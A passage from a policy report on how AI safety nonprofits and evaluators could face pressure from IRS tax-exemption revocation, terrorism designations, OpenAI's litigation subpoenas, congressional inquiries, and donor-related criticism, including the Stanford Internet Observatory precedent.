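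The government could also affect the nonprofits through the companies, as it did with UK AISI in September 2026. If officials asked a company to withhold new models from METR, METR's donors and board would have no say in whether the company agreed.

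## Can the US government take away a safety nonprofit's tax exemption?

The IRS can revoke a charity's 501(c)(3) status, but only after an audit and an internal appeal that together usually take more than a year. The government has a faster route for groups it designates as supporters of terrorism, and the White House has reportedly considered using it against American nonprofits. News reports have named several likely targets of the administration's campaign, none of them an AI safety group.

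### How a revocation proceeds

Dye and Watkins, two lawyers who advise nonprofits, explain the process in *A lawyerly guide to removing tax exempt status*, written for the conservative Capital Research Center. The table combines their estimates with those of Tenenbaum, another nonprofit lawyer, in *How the IRS Can—and Cannot—Revoke Federal Tax-Exempt Status*.

| Stage | What happens | How long it takes |
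|---|---|---|
| Selection | The IRS picks a charity to audit | No fixed time |
| Examination | Agents request records and interview staff | Several months at least, sometimes years |
| Technical advice (optional) | The IRS national office gives an opinion on unsettled law | Several months |
| Proposed revocation | The charity may file a protest | 30 days |
| Internal appeal | A separate IRS office reviews the case | 6–9 months to schedule a meeting, then at least 3 weeks for further evidence, then a decision |
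| Court review | The charity may sue in one of three federal courts | 90 days to file, then often years |

The IRS now selects cases mainly by analyzing data rather than at random, according to Shaw's *Inside Tax-exempt Status Audits, Revocation Challenges*. It also accepts complaints from the public on a standard form, so an AI company that disliked an evaluator's report could file a complaint. *IRS Investigations of Nonprofits* (2026), a guide from the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, lists press reports and referrals from other agencies as further triggers. Sometimes the IRS starts with a compliance check, a voluntary review of forms the charity has already filed.

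An audit begins with a letter requesting documents, usually including bylaws, accounts, tax filings and publications. The charity has 21 days to answer, and agents usually grant about 20 more. Further requests follow. Dye and Watkins's firm is handling an audit that the IRS opened in 2021 and still hasn't finished, partly because it has twice passed the case to a new agent. Tenenbaum lists four possible outcomes, three of which leave the exemption in place: a clean result, a clean result with written advice, and a negotiated agreement.

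A charity keeps its exemption until the IRS issues a final letter at the end of the appeal, and then loses it even if the charity goes to court. Dye and Watkins think it "virtually certain" that no group the administration investigates will finally lose its status before Trump leaves office. That prediction is sound if "finally" means after the courts have ruled, since one recent case took more than eight years from the start of the audit. But a six-month audit and a prompt appeal could produce a final letter in about a year and a half. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the IRS still has time to revoke an exemption if it starts soon and works much faster than usual.

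Few disputes over revoking a tax exemption reach a judge. The Tax Court received more than 20,000 cases in 2024, and Shaw reports that only one concerned a revocation.

### What could give the IRS a proper case

The law forbids 501(c)(3) charities to take part in election campaigns. Four days before the 1992 presidential election, a church called Branch Ministries placed newspaper advertisements urging Christians not to vote for Bill Clinton. According to Church Law & Tax, the IRS revoked the church's exemption in January 1995 and backdated the revocation to the start of 1992. An appeals court upheld the decision, and Judge Buckley, writing for the court, noted that the IRS had never before revoked a genuine church's exemption over politics. An AI policy group could make the same mistake by telling its readers to vote for candidates who support safety testing.

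Charities may lobby only within limits. Publishing test results or explaining a risk is normally educational, while urging legislators to pass a particular testing bill is lobbying. The limits are therefore a bigger concern for advocacy groups than for METR or Redwood, which mainly do research. Encode is less exposed if, as Congress.wiki reports, it is a 501(c)(4) social welfare group, because such groups have much more freedom to lobby.

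An examiner could also question some evaluators' practices. A charity must not serve private interests, and the IRS might ask whether METR and Redwood did so when they investigated OpenAI's agents at OpenAI's request and without pay. Their published report is good evidence that the work served the public. Charities also may not overpay their leaders, a rule that matters to groups competing with AI companies for staff. Paid testing contracts are legal, but the IRS may ask questions if unrelated business brings in a large share of a charity's income.

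A nonprofit that relies on one donor runs the milder risk of being reclassified as a private foundation after an IRS audit. Public charities must show broad support, whereas private foundations usually get their money from one or a few sources. A reclassified group would keep its tax exemption, but it would have to pay a tax on its investment income and follow stricter rules.

A charity can also lose its status for substantial illegal activity, or for conduct contrary to fundamental public policy. The Supreme Court accepted the public policy ground in 1983, in a case about Bob Jones University's ban on interracial dating. The IRS has used that ground almost entirely against racial discrimination in education. The administration is now interpreting discrimination differently. Foxman (2026) reports in *Treasury targets tax exemptions for schools over racial policies* that in September 2026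 the Treasury stepped up an effort to strip exemptions from schools that consider race in admissions or scholarships. A safety group that reserved fellowships for applicants of particular races could face a similar challenge. Its opinions about AI would not be a lawful ground for revoking its exemption, because the First Amendment protects them.

### Who may ask for an audit

Congress passed section 7217 of the tax code in 1998 to keep politicians from interfering in audits. *Internal Revenue Code § 7217* (U.S. Code, 2023) makes it a crime for the president, the vice president, their staffs or cabinet-level officials to ask the IRS, "directly or indirectly", to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. An IRS employee who receives such a request must report it to an inspector general.

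The ban has several gaps:

- It covers requests about a "particular taxpayer", so a president may probably tell the IRS to concentrate on a category of charities.
- The treasury secretary may make written requests that result from a change in tax policy.
- The attorney general is exempt, and members of Congress are not on the list at all.
- The Justice Department, which answers to the president, would have to prosecute any violation.

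The ban also leaves out Treasury officials below the secretary. In a letter to the IRS, Doggett and Sewell (2026), two House Democrats, describe it as covering the treasury secretary's staff, but the only staff the statute names are those of the White House and the vice president. If an aide passed on the secretary's wishes, that could still count as an indirect request by the secretary. Dye and Watkins say it isn't clear what remedy a charity would have if it proved such a request.

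Section 6103 requires the IRS to keep tax information secret, including whether it is investigating someone. Officials elsewhere in the Treasury may see a charity's file only if their tax duties require it, and unlawful disclosure is a felony. The rule protects charities from leaks, but it also prevents the public from learning which groups are under audit unless the groups or the press reveal it.

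Charities can also defend themselves in court. A charity can resist an IRS summons by pointing to specific facts that suggest bad faith. It can also argue selective enforcement, but it must show both that the IRS took no action against similar groups and that the IRS singled it out for an improper reason, such as punishing speech. ICNL describes that standard as relatively high.

### Faster routes

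The examination is the easiest stage to shorten. Its rules are mostly in the Internal Revenue Manual, the IRS's own handbook, which "does not carry the force of law", according to a Tax Court judge quoted by Shaw. The administration could rewrite the manual and assign more agents to a case. The right to go to court is in a statute, so only Congress could remove it. Nonprofit Brief's *How the IRS Actually Revokes Tax-Exempt Status* (2026) notes that the IRS need not offer an internal appeal conference if it concludes that delay would harm the government's interests, as in cases of fraud.

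A criminal investigation bypasses the audit process. The IRS has a separate criminal division, which can act on referrals from other law enforcement agencies, summon documents and recommend prosecution. It may investigate a group during an ordinary audit, and the IRS instructs its auditors not to mention it. Prosecutors generally have to prove intent, so a group that made an honest mistake on a form has less to fear. A policy dispute would be unlikely to lead to a conviction, but the investigation could still damage the charity.

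The fastest route is section 501(p), which automatically suspends a group's exemption when the executive branch designates the group as supporting terrorism. The IRS need not investigate first. Donors can't deduct gifts to the group during the suspension. The Congressional Research Service's *Suspending the Tax-Exempt Status of Terrorist and Terrorist Supporting Organizations* explains that the group can't challenge the suspension, though it may recover overpaid tax if the designation was a mistake. The group can contest the designation in federal court.

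Section 501(p) of the tax code suspends the tax exemption of groups designated as terrorist organizations. The Council on Foundations' *S.3445/H.R.6800 Bill Summary* lists three ways to designate a group, of which the government has used only one, which relies on emergency economic powers. Nonprofit Brief cites Tenenbaum's count of about ten organizations whose exemptions have been suspended in two decades. A bill in Congress would extend section 501(p) to a new category of "terrorist supporting organizations".

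On November 6, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had spent months on an executive order that would use a different route. Lee (2026), in *Draconian Trump Executive Order Could Strip Art Orgs of Nonprofit Status*, identifies the provision as section 501(p)(2)(C), which lets a president designate groups by executive order. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties* relays the Journal's report and its sources' warning that Trump might never sign the order. A White House official called discussion of an order speculative, and in April the White House had denied drafting one.

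A former New York state lawyer told the Journal that the provision is attractive because it applies to domestic groups, according to *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (Executive Watch, 2026), a commentary hostile to the administration. An AI evaluator would be a very unlikely target, because the law still covers only groups that support terrorism as other federal statutes define it. But the president would apply that definition first, and a court would review the decision only after the group had lost its exemption.

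### The record since September 2025

The current campaign began after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on September 10, 2025. On September 25, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7), which tells the IRS to ensure that no tax-exempt group is "directly or indirectly financing political violence or domestic terrorism" and to refer offenders to the Justice Department. Arnold & Porter's *Turning Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets* (2025) warns that acting against groups for the beliefs they express would raise serious First Amendment problems. Bloomberg Government's *Strong Policies Shield Tax-Exempts From ‘Domestic Terror’ Probes* points out that the memorandum gives the president no power to revoke an exemption himself.

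In late August 2026 the New York Post reported that aides to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking exemptions. *Trump admin set to target George Soros nonprofit, Southern Poverty Law Center* (Franey 2026) named three organizations: the Council on American-Islamic Relations (CAIR), the Southern Poverty Law Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations. An official complained to the Post that some people were "moving too slowly at the IRS". Section 7217 forbids only pressure about specific charities, and this complaint could have been about general priorities instead.

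On September 2, the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock wrote to Bessent and the IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, asking for the blueprint and the names of officials who had recommended groups for review (Senate Finance Committee, 2026). They wanted an answer by September 15. Doggett and Sewell had sent the IRS sixteen questions in April and complained on September 1 that it had answered none. Bisignano had earlier told lawmakers that he was "100 percent" committed to an IRS free of political targeting, and that the president's criticism of opponents did not influence the agency.

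On November 17 The New York Times described a leaked internal IRS memo about a task force at FBI headquarters. About a dozen IRS officials worked with the task force, and the agency "initiated at least four criminal investigations" into left-wing groups, according to the Times's account as relayed in Talking Points Memo's *A Peek at What We Still Don’t Know*. The memo covers March to July 2026. *The IRS Has Launched at Least 4 Criminal Probes Into Left-Wing Groups* (Walker, 2026) says the memo doesn't identify the groups, but the Times saw only six of its eight pages, and the other two apparently named them. Officials also looked at the finances of people arrested while protesting outside a New Jersey immigration jail, and of organizations they suspected of funding the protests.

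Courts have not yet ruled on any of this. The legal group Protect Democracy has filed lawsuits that seek records and don't challenge any revocation, although the New York Post described it as suing over the misuse of the tax code. American Oversight's *Protect Democracy Sues for Records on Reported Trump Administration Efforts to Investigate* (2025) announced the first lawsuit, which sought lists of targeted nonprofits, in November 2025. American Oversight's *Lawsuit Seeks Records on White House’s Potential IRS Weaponization* (2026) announced another, about White House influence on the IRS, on April 22. A week later, Protect Democracy (2026) sued for the instructions the IRS had received about NSPM-7.

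The IRS had told the group in January that it could find no such records. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Protect Democracy Project v. Internal Revenue Service* (2026) shows that the case had progressed only to routine status reports by September. The January answer may have been accurate, since the IRS's criminal division reportedly did not join the task force until March.

The PROOF Act, which Doggett and Sewell introduced on September 3, would write procedural protections for audited nonprofits into law, making the examination stage harder to shorten. The bill will lapse if it isn't enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then have majorities and could reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it.

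The accounts repeatedly name the same few groups. Earlier, in 2025, Trump called for Harvard to lose its exemption, a federal prosecutor questioned the Wikimedia Foundation's, and a private group filed a complaint against the Gates Foundation. Congress and companies have made inquiries into AI groups, but none of the accounts of the IRS campaign names an AI safety group. This is only moderately reassuring, because the four groups under criminal investigation remain unidentified and the law keeps ordinary audits confidential.

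### The case for a crackdown

The administration says it wants to stop tax-exempt money from paying for violence. That is a legitimate aim, and funding violence is already a legal ground for revoking an exemption. The officials behind the Treasury plan call their targets "bogus" charities and rely partly on a 2025 presidential order about nonprofits with a "substantial illegal purpose". An exemption is also a public subsidy, so taxpayers can reasonably ask who receives it.

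House Republicans argue that oversight has been too weak. In January 2026, as a scandal unfolded in Minnesota, all the Republicans on the Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, urged the IRS to take "a more hands-on approach" to nonprofits, including by revoking exemptions. Recent figures support their view that oversight is weak. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tax-Exempt Companies Ignoring Current Climate Do So at Own Peril* (2025), audits of tax-exempt groups fell by 34% in 2024 to a new low. The IRS rejected fewer than 1% of exemption applications in fiscal year 2024.

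Republicans also remember the 2013 controversy over how the IRS treated conservative groups' applications, which led to a two-year bipartisan Senate investigation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Scrutiny of Tax-Exempt Status Leaves Democrats Skittish* reports that the Justice Department released a 200-page account of alleged targeting of religious nonprofits under President Biden. If those allegations are true, the administration is right that earlier officials abused the system.

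These arguments justify more audits with neutral selection rules, but not starting with a list of opponents. Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute, whom Doggett and Sewell quote, wrote the day after the Post's report that the IRS "is not supposed to apply an ideological line". The reported wish to finish much of the work before the midterm elections is also hard to reconcile with enforcement based on each charity's conduct.

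### What revocation would cost

Suppose an evaluator receives $20 million in grants in a year and spends $18 million. If it lost its tax exemption, it would have to file a corporate tax return. If the IRS counted the grants as income and allowed all the spending as deductions, the evaluator would owe 21% of the $2 million surplus, or $420,000, which is about 2% of its grants.

The tax bill could be larger in a year when a nonprofit records several years of funding at once, as Redwood seems to have done in 2021. Its filing for that year shows a surplus of $11.6 million, on which the tax would have been about $2.4 million under the same assumptions.

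In practice the evaluator would probably owe much less, because the tax code excludes gifts from income. According to IRS guidance, an organization that has lost its exemption doesn't normally owe income tax on gifts, and a 1989 Tax Court decision against an organization called Synanon is a narrow exception. If all $20 million were gifts, the evaluator would owe tax only on other income, such as the return on its reserve. A $9 million reserve earning 4% would bring in $360,000, on which the tax would be at most $75,600. Payments for services, such as those under METR's contract with the European AI Office, would still be taxable, and a grant that in effect buys a specified piece of work might be too.

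The tax is a serious threat to a foundation with a large investment income, but a minor one to a group that spends most of what it raises. The Post estimated that, at the 21% rate, Soros's network would have owed $163.6 million for 2024 and the Southern Poverty Law Center about $354,000.

An evaluator would lose more from donors' reactions than from the tax itself. Suppose that all $20 million comes from wealthy individuals whose deductions save them 35 cents on each dollar, so their gifts cost them $13 million after tax. If they were willing to spend only that much without the deduction, the evaluator would receive $13 million and fall $5 million short of its costs. That shortfall is about twelve times the $420,000 tax bill. Under the IRS guidance, gifts from individuals after public notice of a revocation are also subject to gift tax, which could deter the largest donors. While a court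 reviews the revocation, individuals can still deduct gifts, but only up to $1,000 each.

A private foundation that funds a group without charitable status must supervise how the group spends the money and report on it to the IRS. Some foundations would accept the extra work for an evaluator they valued. Others have rules that limit them to funding charities, or would not want to attract attention. For evaluators that rely on foundation grants, this could matter more than the lost deductions, since the foundations' donors have already taken theirs.

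A foundation also has more to lose if its own exemption is revoked. According to ICNL, if the IRS terminates a private foundation's status, the foundation may owe a tax equal to its past tax benefits, up to the value of its net assets. Pressure on one large funder could therefore hurt several evaluators without any action against them.

Tenenbaum stresses that even after a revocation, the IRS can't seize a nonprofit's assets or take control of it. The group could correct the problem and apply again, or transfer its assets to another charity. If the IRS didn't rule on a new application within 270 days, the applicant could ask a court to decide. State governments can also investigate charities, though Benesch's *Policing Ideology Through the Tax Code?* reports that Democratic-led states have passed laws to protect nonprofits from politically motivated federal action. A state can't restore a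 federal deduction, however.

### What an investigation would cost

An IRS investigation costs a charity money from the start, even if the IRS finds nothing wrong. The charity has to hire specialist lawyers, collect years of records and prepare staff for interviews. METR's leaders, for example, would have to answer the IRS while running projects inside AI companies. Even if a charity kept its exemption after a three-year investigation, it would have lost the time its staff spent responding.

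Donors may react before the IRS reaches any conclusion. The law bars the agency from announcing an audit, but a bank that receives a summons will know about it, as will any funder the charity tells. A reported plan to investigate a few groups can also change the behavior of many others. Bloomberg Government's *How the Trump Administration Could Target Nonprofits, Explained* found that concern about the IRS had led many groups to delete references to diversity from their websites. The Gates Foundation changed a scholarship program within days of the complaint against it. These changes happened without any revocation, though some may have brought groups into line with the law.

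Evaluators have an additional problem because they hold AI companies' secrets. An IRS examiner could ask METR for contracts, correspondence or unpublished reports, including material that METR had promised to keep confidential, and could also summon records from the companies. The IRS would have to keep everything secret, but administration officials have reportedly gone through nonprofits' bank records to decide which groups to call supporters of terrorism. A company might therefore reasonably doubt that its information would stay inside the agency, and could show the evaluator less.

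## What other pressure do safety nonprofits face?

In the publicly known cases, the pressure on AI safety groups has come from OpenAI's lawyers, a senator and political opponents rather than the IRS. Most of it fell on groups that campaign for laws, not on private testers such as METR and Redwood. But research bodies can face pressure too. The closest precedent is the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied abuse of social media and shrank in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional demands.

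### OpenAI's subpoenas

In a US federal lawsuit, either side's lawyers can send a subpoena, a binding demand for documents or testimony, to people outside the case without first asking a judge. OpenAI did this in 2025 while defending itself against Elon Musk, who co-founded the company, put $38 million into it and later sued to stop it from becoming a for-profit business.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits had disclosed receiving subpoenas. Two were the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' conduct, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. The other five were Encode, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity (CANI).

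A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, at his home during dinner in August. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that he kept quiet about it until the governor had signed SB 53, a California law that Encode had worked on. The law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. In October, Calvin accused OpenAI of using the Musk lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

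OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, responded by publishing the list of documents the company had wanted from Encode. The table summarizes the list, which thezvi reprinted in full with hostile commentary in *OpenAI #15*.

| Request | What OpenAI wanted | Connection to Musk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents on any part Musk played in founding Encode | Direct |
| 2 and 3 | Documents on contacts or coordination with Musk, FLI, Meta or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, concerning OpenAI or the lawsuit | Direct for Musk, looser for the others |
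| 4 | Documents on gifts, loans or investments from Musk | Direct |
| 5 | The names of all Encode's funders, with amounts and dates | Relevant only if Musk gave through someone else |
| 6 | All documents on OpenAI's governance or structure | None stated |
| 7 | All documents on SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI | Musk's involvement is only one example of what OpenAI wanted |
| 8 | Documents on Musk's links with an open letter to OpenAI | Direct |
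| 9 | Documents on Musk's February 2025 offer to buy OpenAI, or on any other bid | Direct for Musk's own bid |

OpenAI made similarly broad demands of other groups. It asked The Midas Project for all its funding sources and for everything it had on OpenAI's governance. It reportedly asked Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology for its documents on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and on another California bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

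### OpenAI's reasons

Kwon said Encode had been quick to file a brief supporting Musk and had not fully disclosed its funding, so OpenAI wanted to know whether the group was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary made the same argument about the other groups and wanted to know whether their backers owned stakes in OpenAI's rivals.

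The suspicion about Musk himself had some basis. In February 2025 he texted Zuckerberg to ask whether Zuckerberg would join a bid for OpenAI's intellectual property, according to court filings described in Fortune (2026). OpenAI still has a web page accusing Musk of leading a smear campaign and coordinating with Zuckerberg, but the page does not name any of the seven nonprofits.

The evidence against the nonprofits was much weaker. OpenAI suspected CANI of ties to Musk partly because its chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple who owned the company said they had named it after the street, which used to be Tesla Street. OpenAI also accused CANI of breaking lobbying law in a complaint to California's political ethics regulator, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). Encode says that Musk has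 never funded it or spoken to its staff. Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, pointed out that its public tax filing showed income of less than $75,000 for the previous year.

Kwon defended the word "all" in the SB 53 request as standard language that lawyers on each side negotiate down. Lawyers do often start with broad requests, and even thezvi, who was critical, thought the request about Musk's money was reasonable. But OpenAI didn't need Encode's conversations with legislators to find out whether Musk was funding the group. At least one group had also answered the question about Musk without a subpoena. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told Field that her group had met OpenAI months earlier and said it had no relationship with him.

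The SB 53 request also looked worse because OpenAI sent it while the legislature was still considering the bill. The company says it did not oppose SB 53, but it asked the governor to treat developers as compliant if they had already signed a safety agreement with a federal agency. Developers could then have met the state's rules through a voluntary testing agreement with the US center. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, warned publicly that the company must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

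The requests about Musk could have come from an honest suspicion, though one with little evidence behind it. The requests about SB 53 and OpenAI's governance are hard to explain that way, and they would have shown OpenAI its opponents' strategy in detail, whether or not that was the purpose.

### How the subpoenas ended

The judge handling this part of the case at first accepted that Musk's bid was relevant, in a July 9 order that Quartz describes. In August the judge said the court was reconsidering after seeing how much OpenAI was "attempting to drive through this opening". On August 29 the judge blocked further demands for evidence about the bid and Meta's part in it until later in the case, according to *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025).

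The ruling therefore concerned one line of inquiry and did not settle whether OpenAI could ask Encode about SB 53. The subpoenas continued, and FLI received one on October 2, more than a month after the ruling. Its president had personally received one in August.

Someone outside a lawsuit who objects to a subpoena in writing usually doesn't have to hand over the documents unless the party that sent it gets a court order. Encode objected, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Kwon says the two sides' lawyers had civil exchanges in which Encode's lawyer denied having some of the material and refused to discuss the rest. In October, Kwon wrote that discovery, the period for gathering evidence, had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. Johnston also did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for.

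OpenAI completed its conversion that same month. On May 18, 2026, a jury found that Musk had filed his lawsuit too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The result did not depend on who had funded OpenAI's critics, and OpenAI has published no evidence that Musk paid Encode or The Midas Project.

### Senator Cruz's inquiries

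In April 2025, Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to the Future of Privacy Forum about its support for President Biden's executive order on AI. The Forum is a nonprofit that works on privacy and AI policy. Cruz asked how it had used grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025). He believed it had used federal money to press states to pass AI laws, including a Texas bill modeled on European rules.

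The question itself counts as accountability rather than pressure, because Congress funds federal grants and may ask how the money was spent. But Cruz's office had already judged the Forum, calling it a "woke AI nonprofit" in the Senate Commerce Committee press release *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. A group that receives such a letter has reason to think the senator objects to its opinions as well as its spending.

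Cruz had earlier targeted a group with closer ties to AI testing. While Merrick Garland was attorney general, Cruz asked the Justice Department to check whether foreign groups should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, he singled out the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit. The centre had co-hosted a conference in San Francisco, lobbied federal officials, commented on agencies' proposals and spoken at a Senate forum.

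The Act exempts academic and scientific work, but the Justice Department denies the exemption to people who also engage in political activity. A foreign evaluator that publishes test results would have a good claim to the exemption, but a weaker one if the same staff also urged Congress to act on the results.

### The charge that safety groups are fronts

Members of the administration and the AI industry have also accused AI safety advocates of serving corporate or partisan interests. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic on X of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was exaggerating dangers to get rules that suited it. He blamed the company for the spread of state AI laws. He has also attacked donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. In 2026 other critics described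 safety groups as fronts for Anthropic or for Democratic donors.

The critics can point to real political, financial and family ties. Coefficient Giving is the field's largest funder, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, has given heavily to Democratic candidates and was an early investor in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, Coefficient's co-founder and a former Redwood director, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Jaan Tallinn has ties to both Anthropic and SaferAI.

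Donors have also paid people who work inside government. A 1970 law lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows in Congress and federal agencies. The Horizon Institute for Public Service has used this law and money from Coefficient to place fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that such fellows should not work on issues where their funders have policy interests. Congressional staff might take a fellow's advice as neutral expertise without knowing who pays the fellow.

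Anthropic has added to the suspicion by funding a network of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, that supports stricter AI rules (Bloomberg, 2026). Critics have faulted Public First, the group that leads the network, for limited donor disclosure. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a rival network with over $125 million from AI investors, including leaders of OpenAI and Palantir. The center accuses two of the network's super PACs of hiding how they spend their money, which they deny.

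Safety groups reply that they share donors because few people fund this work, and that these donors do not give them orders. Many also say their views are sincere. Encode's founder, Sneha Revanur, said her group respects OpenAI and wants its mission to succeed.

METR's record is the best test of the accusation, at least for evaluators. METR publicly disputed parts of Anthropic's risk reports twice in 2026, which a front for the company would not have done. The Midas Project's record is just as inconsistent with the charge that it works for Musk, since Johnston has said that Musk runs his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looks "saintly in comparison".

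The claim about Democratic donors is partly true of the funding but misleading about the politics. Republicans sponsored the bill to write the US center into law and asked the White House to let it publish. METR's supporters are also too varied to fit the description of a single donor's network.

However, donors also influence which questions researchers ask. METR's record does not resolve this subtler part of the criticism, because such a bias would not show up as a false result. If the main funders worry most about AI systems escaping human control, the field will produce more studies of that danger than of discrimination or lost jobs, for example. Legislators could then get a lopsided view of AI's risks even if every study were accurate. Outsiders could judge this bias better if METR and other groups published how much each donor gives.

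### Why campaigners were the easier targets

Most of the subpoenaed groups had publicly challenged OpenAI. Encode filed its brief in support of Musk's side, the San Francisco Foundation asked California's attorney general to protect the OpenAI nonprofit's assets, and The Midas Project organized an open letter that gathered more than 10,000 signatures. OpenAI could plausibly tie each of these groups to the lawsuit, which it could not do with a group that had only tested its models.

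OpenAI can also pressure testers more simply, by ending their access. In July 2026, however, it invited METR and Redwood to investigate its agents, less than a year after subpoenaing its critics.

The line between testing and campaigning is not always clear. Two campaign groups, the Midas Project and FLI, do some of an evaluator's work. The Midas Project doesn't test models, but it examines whether companies keep their promises, and it helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report on OpenAI's history. FLI grades AI companies on their safety practices. Evaluators, in turn, increasingly advise governments, which draws more attention from people who oppose regulation.

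### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group, in 2019. Part of its work resembled AI evaluation. In December 2023, for example, it reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers used to train image generators, and the dataset's makers took it offline.

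The observatory came under pressure because of its work on elections. In 2020 it joined other research groups in the Election Integrity Partnership, which tracked false claims about voting and reported some of them to social media companies. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued that the government had used the researchers to get companies to remove speech that it could not lawfully censor itself. The committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023. The next month, America First Legal, a conservative group, sued Stanford and several of the researchers on behalf of two people who said the partnership had helped censor them.

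Stamos stepped down as director that November. In June 2024 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Stanford had not renewed the contract of Renée DiResta, the observatory's research manager, and that only a few staff would remain. The group would no longer study elections. Stanford had by then spent millions of dollars on legal defense.

Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants would soon run out, that the group was looking for new money, and that work on child safety would continue under new leadership. The university also said that lawsuits and congressional investigations were chilling legitimate research.

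Stanford's account and Platformer's can be reconciled. Grants end, and many research centers close for that reason. But a group under subpoena is risky to fund, and its leaders have less time to raise money. The pressure may have worked mainly by making the money harder to replace, without anyone ordering Stanford to close anything.

About two weeks after the cutbacks became public, the Supreme Court threw out *Murthy v. Missouri*, a related case against the federal government, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government caused their injuries. The ruling did not cover the suit against Stanford, and it came too late to affect the cutbacks.

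AI evaluators differ from the observatory in several ways. The observatory studied what citizens said online, which drew it into a dispute about free speech, whereas evaluators mostly study software. Stanford could also pay for years of litigation, which few AI groups could. But Stanford could decide how much of the observatory to keep, while METR's own board decides its future.

### What an inquiry costs

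An organization that receives a subpoena pays for lawyers whether or not it has done anything wrong. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that complying with OpenAI's subpoenas would be expensive because of the searches involved, and that asking a court to cancel the subpoenas would cost just as much. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay.

Subpoenas are hardest on the smallest groups. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thinks saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A $20,000 legal bill would have taken more than a quarter of The Midas Project's yearly income, which Johnston put at no more than $75,000, but only about 0.15% of METR's 2024 income.

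Small groups also lose more working time. Encode had three full-time employees when the subpoenas arrived, and Calvin, its general counsel, called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston had no colleagues to take over his work while he dealt with OpenAI's demands.

After the subpoenas, Johnston also tried to buy insurance against legal costs, and every insurer he approached refused. At least one said it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Landymore, in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*, relays Johnston's view that making a group uninsurable could be another way to constrain its speech. If he is right, a group that has survived one legal demand has to face the next without insurance. The evidence is Johnston's own account, however, and insurers might have hesitated over such a tiny group anyway.

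Sources and donors may be harder to replace than money. OpenAI's request would have covered the confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees that The OpenAI Files drew on, as well as private information about signatories in the open letter's records. Even if a group never hands anything over, a former employee who hears about such a demand may decide not to talk. Evaluators depend on similar trust from the companies and staff who share unpublished information with them.

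A demand for every funder's name could also deter donors who prefer to give privately. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the subpoenas were one reason nonprofit and foundation leaders were uneasy about the OpenAI Foundation, which shares all but one of its board members with the company. As more of the new AI money passes through the foundation, groups that criticize OpenAI may have to decide whether to apply for the foundation's grants.

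## Would writing the US center into law protect it?

The main bill to write the US center into law would stop a commerce secretary from closing it without Congress's approval. It would not have prevented the loss of the center's director in April 2026, the halt to its model assessments or the White House's growing role in running it. Congress had not passed the bill by the November elections. Being written into law also did not protect two older bodies in 2025, when the administration took over the US Institute of Peace and Congress withdrew the Corporation for Public Broadcasting's funding.

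### What the House bill provides

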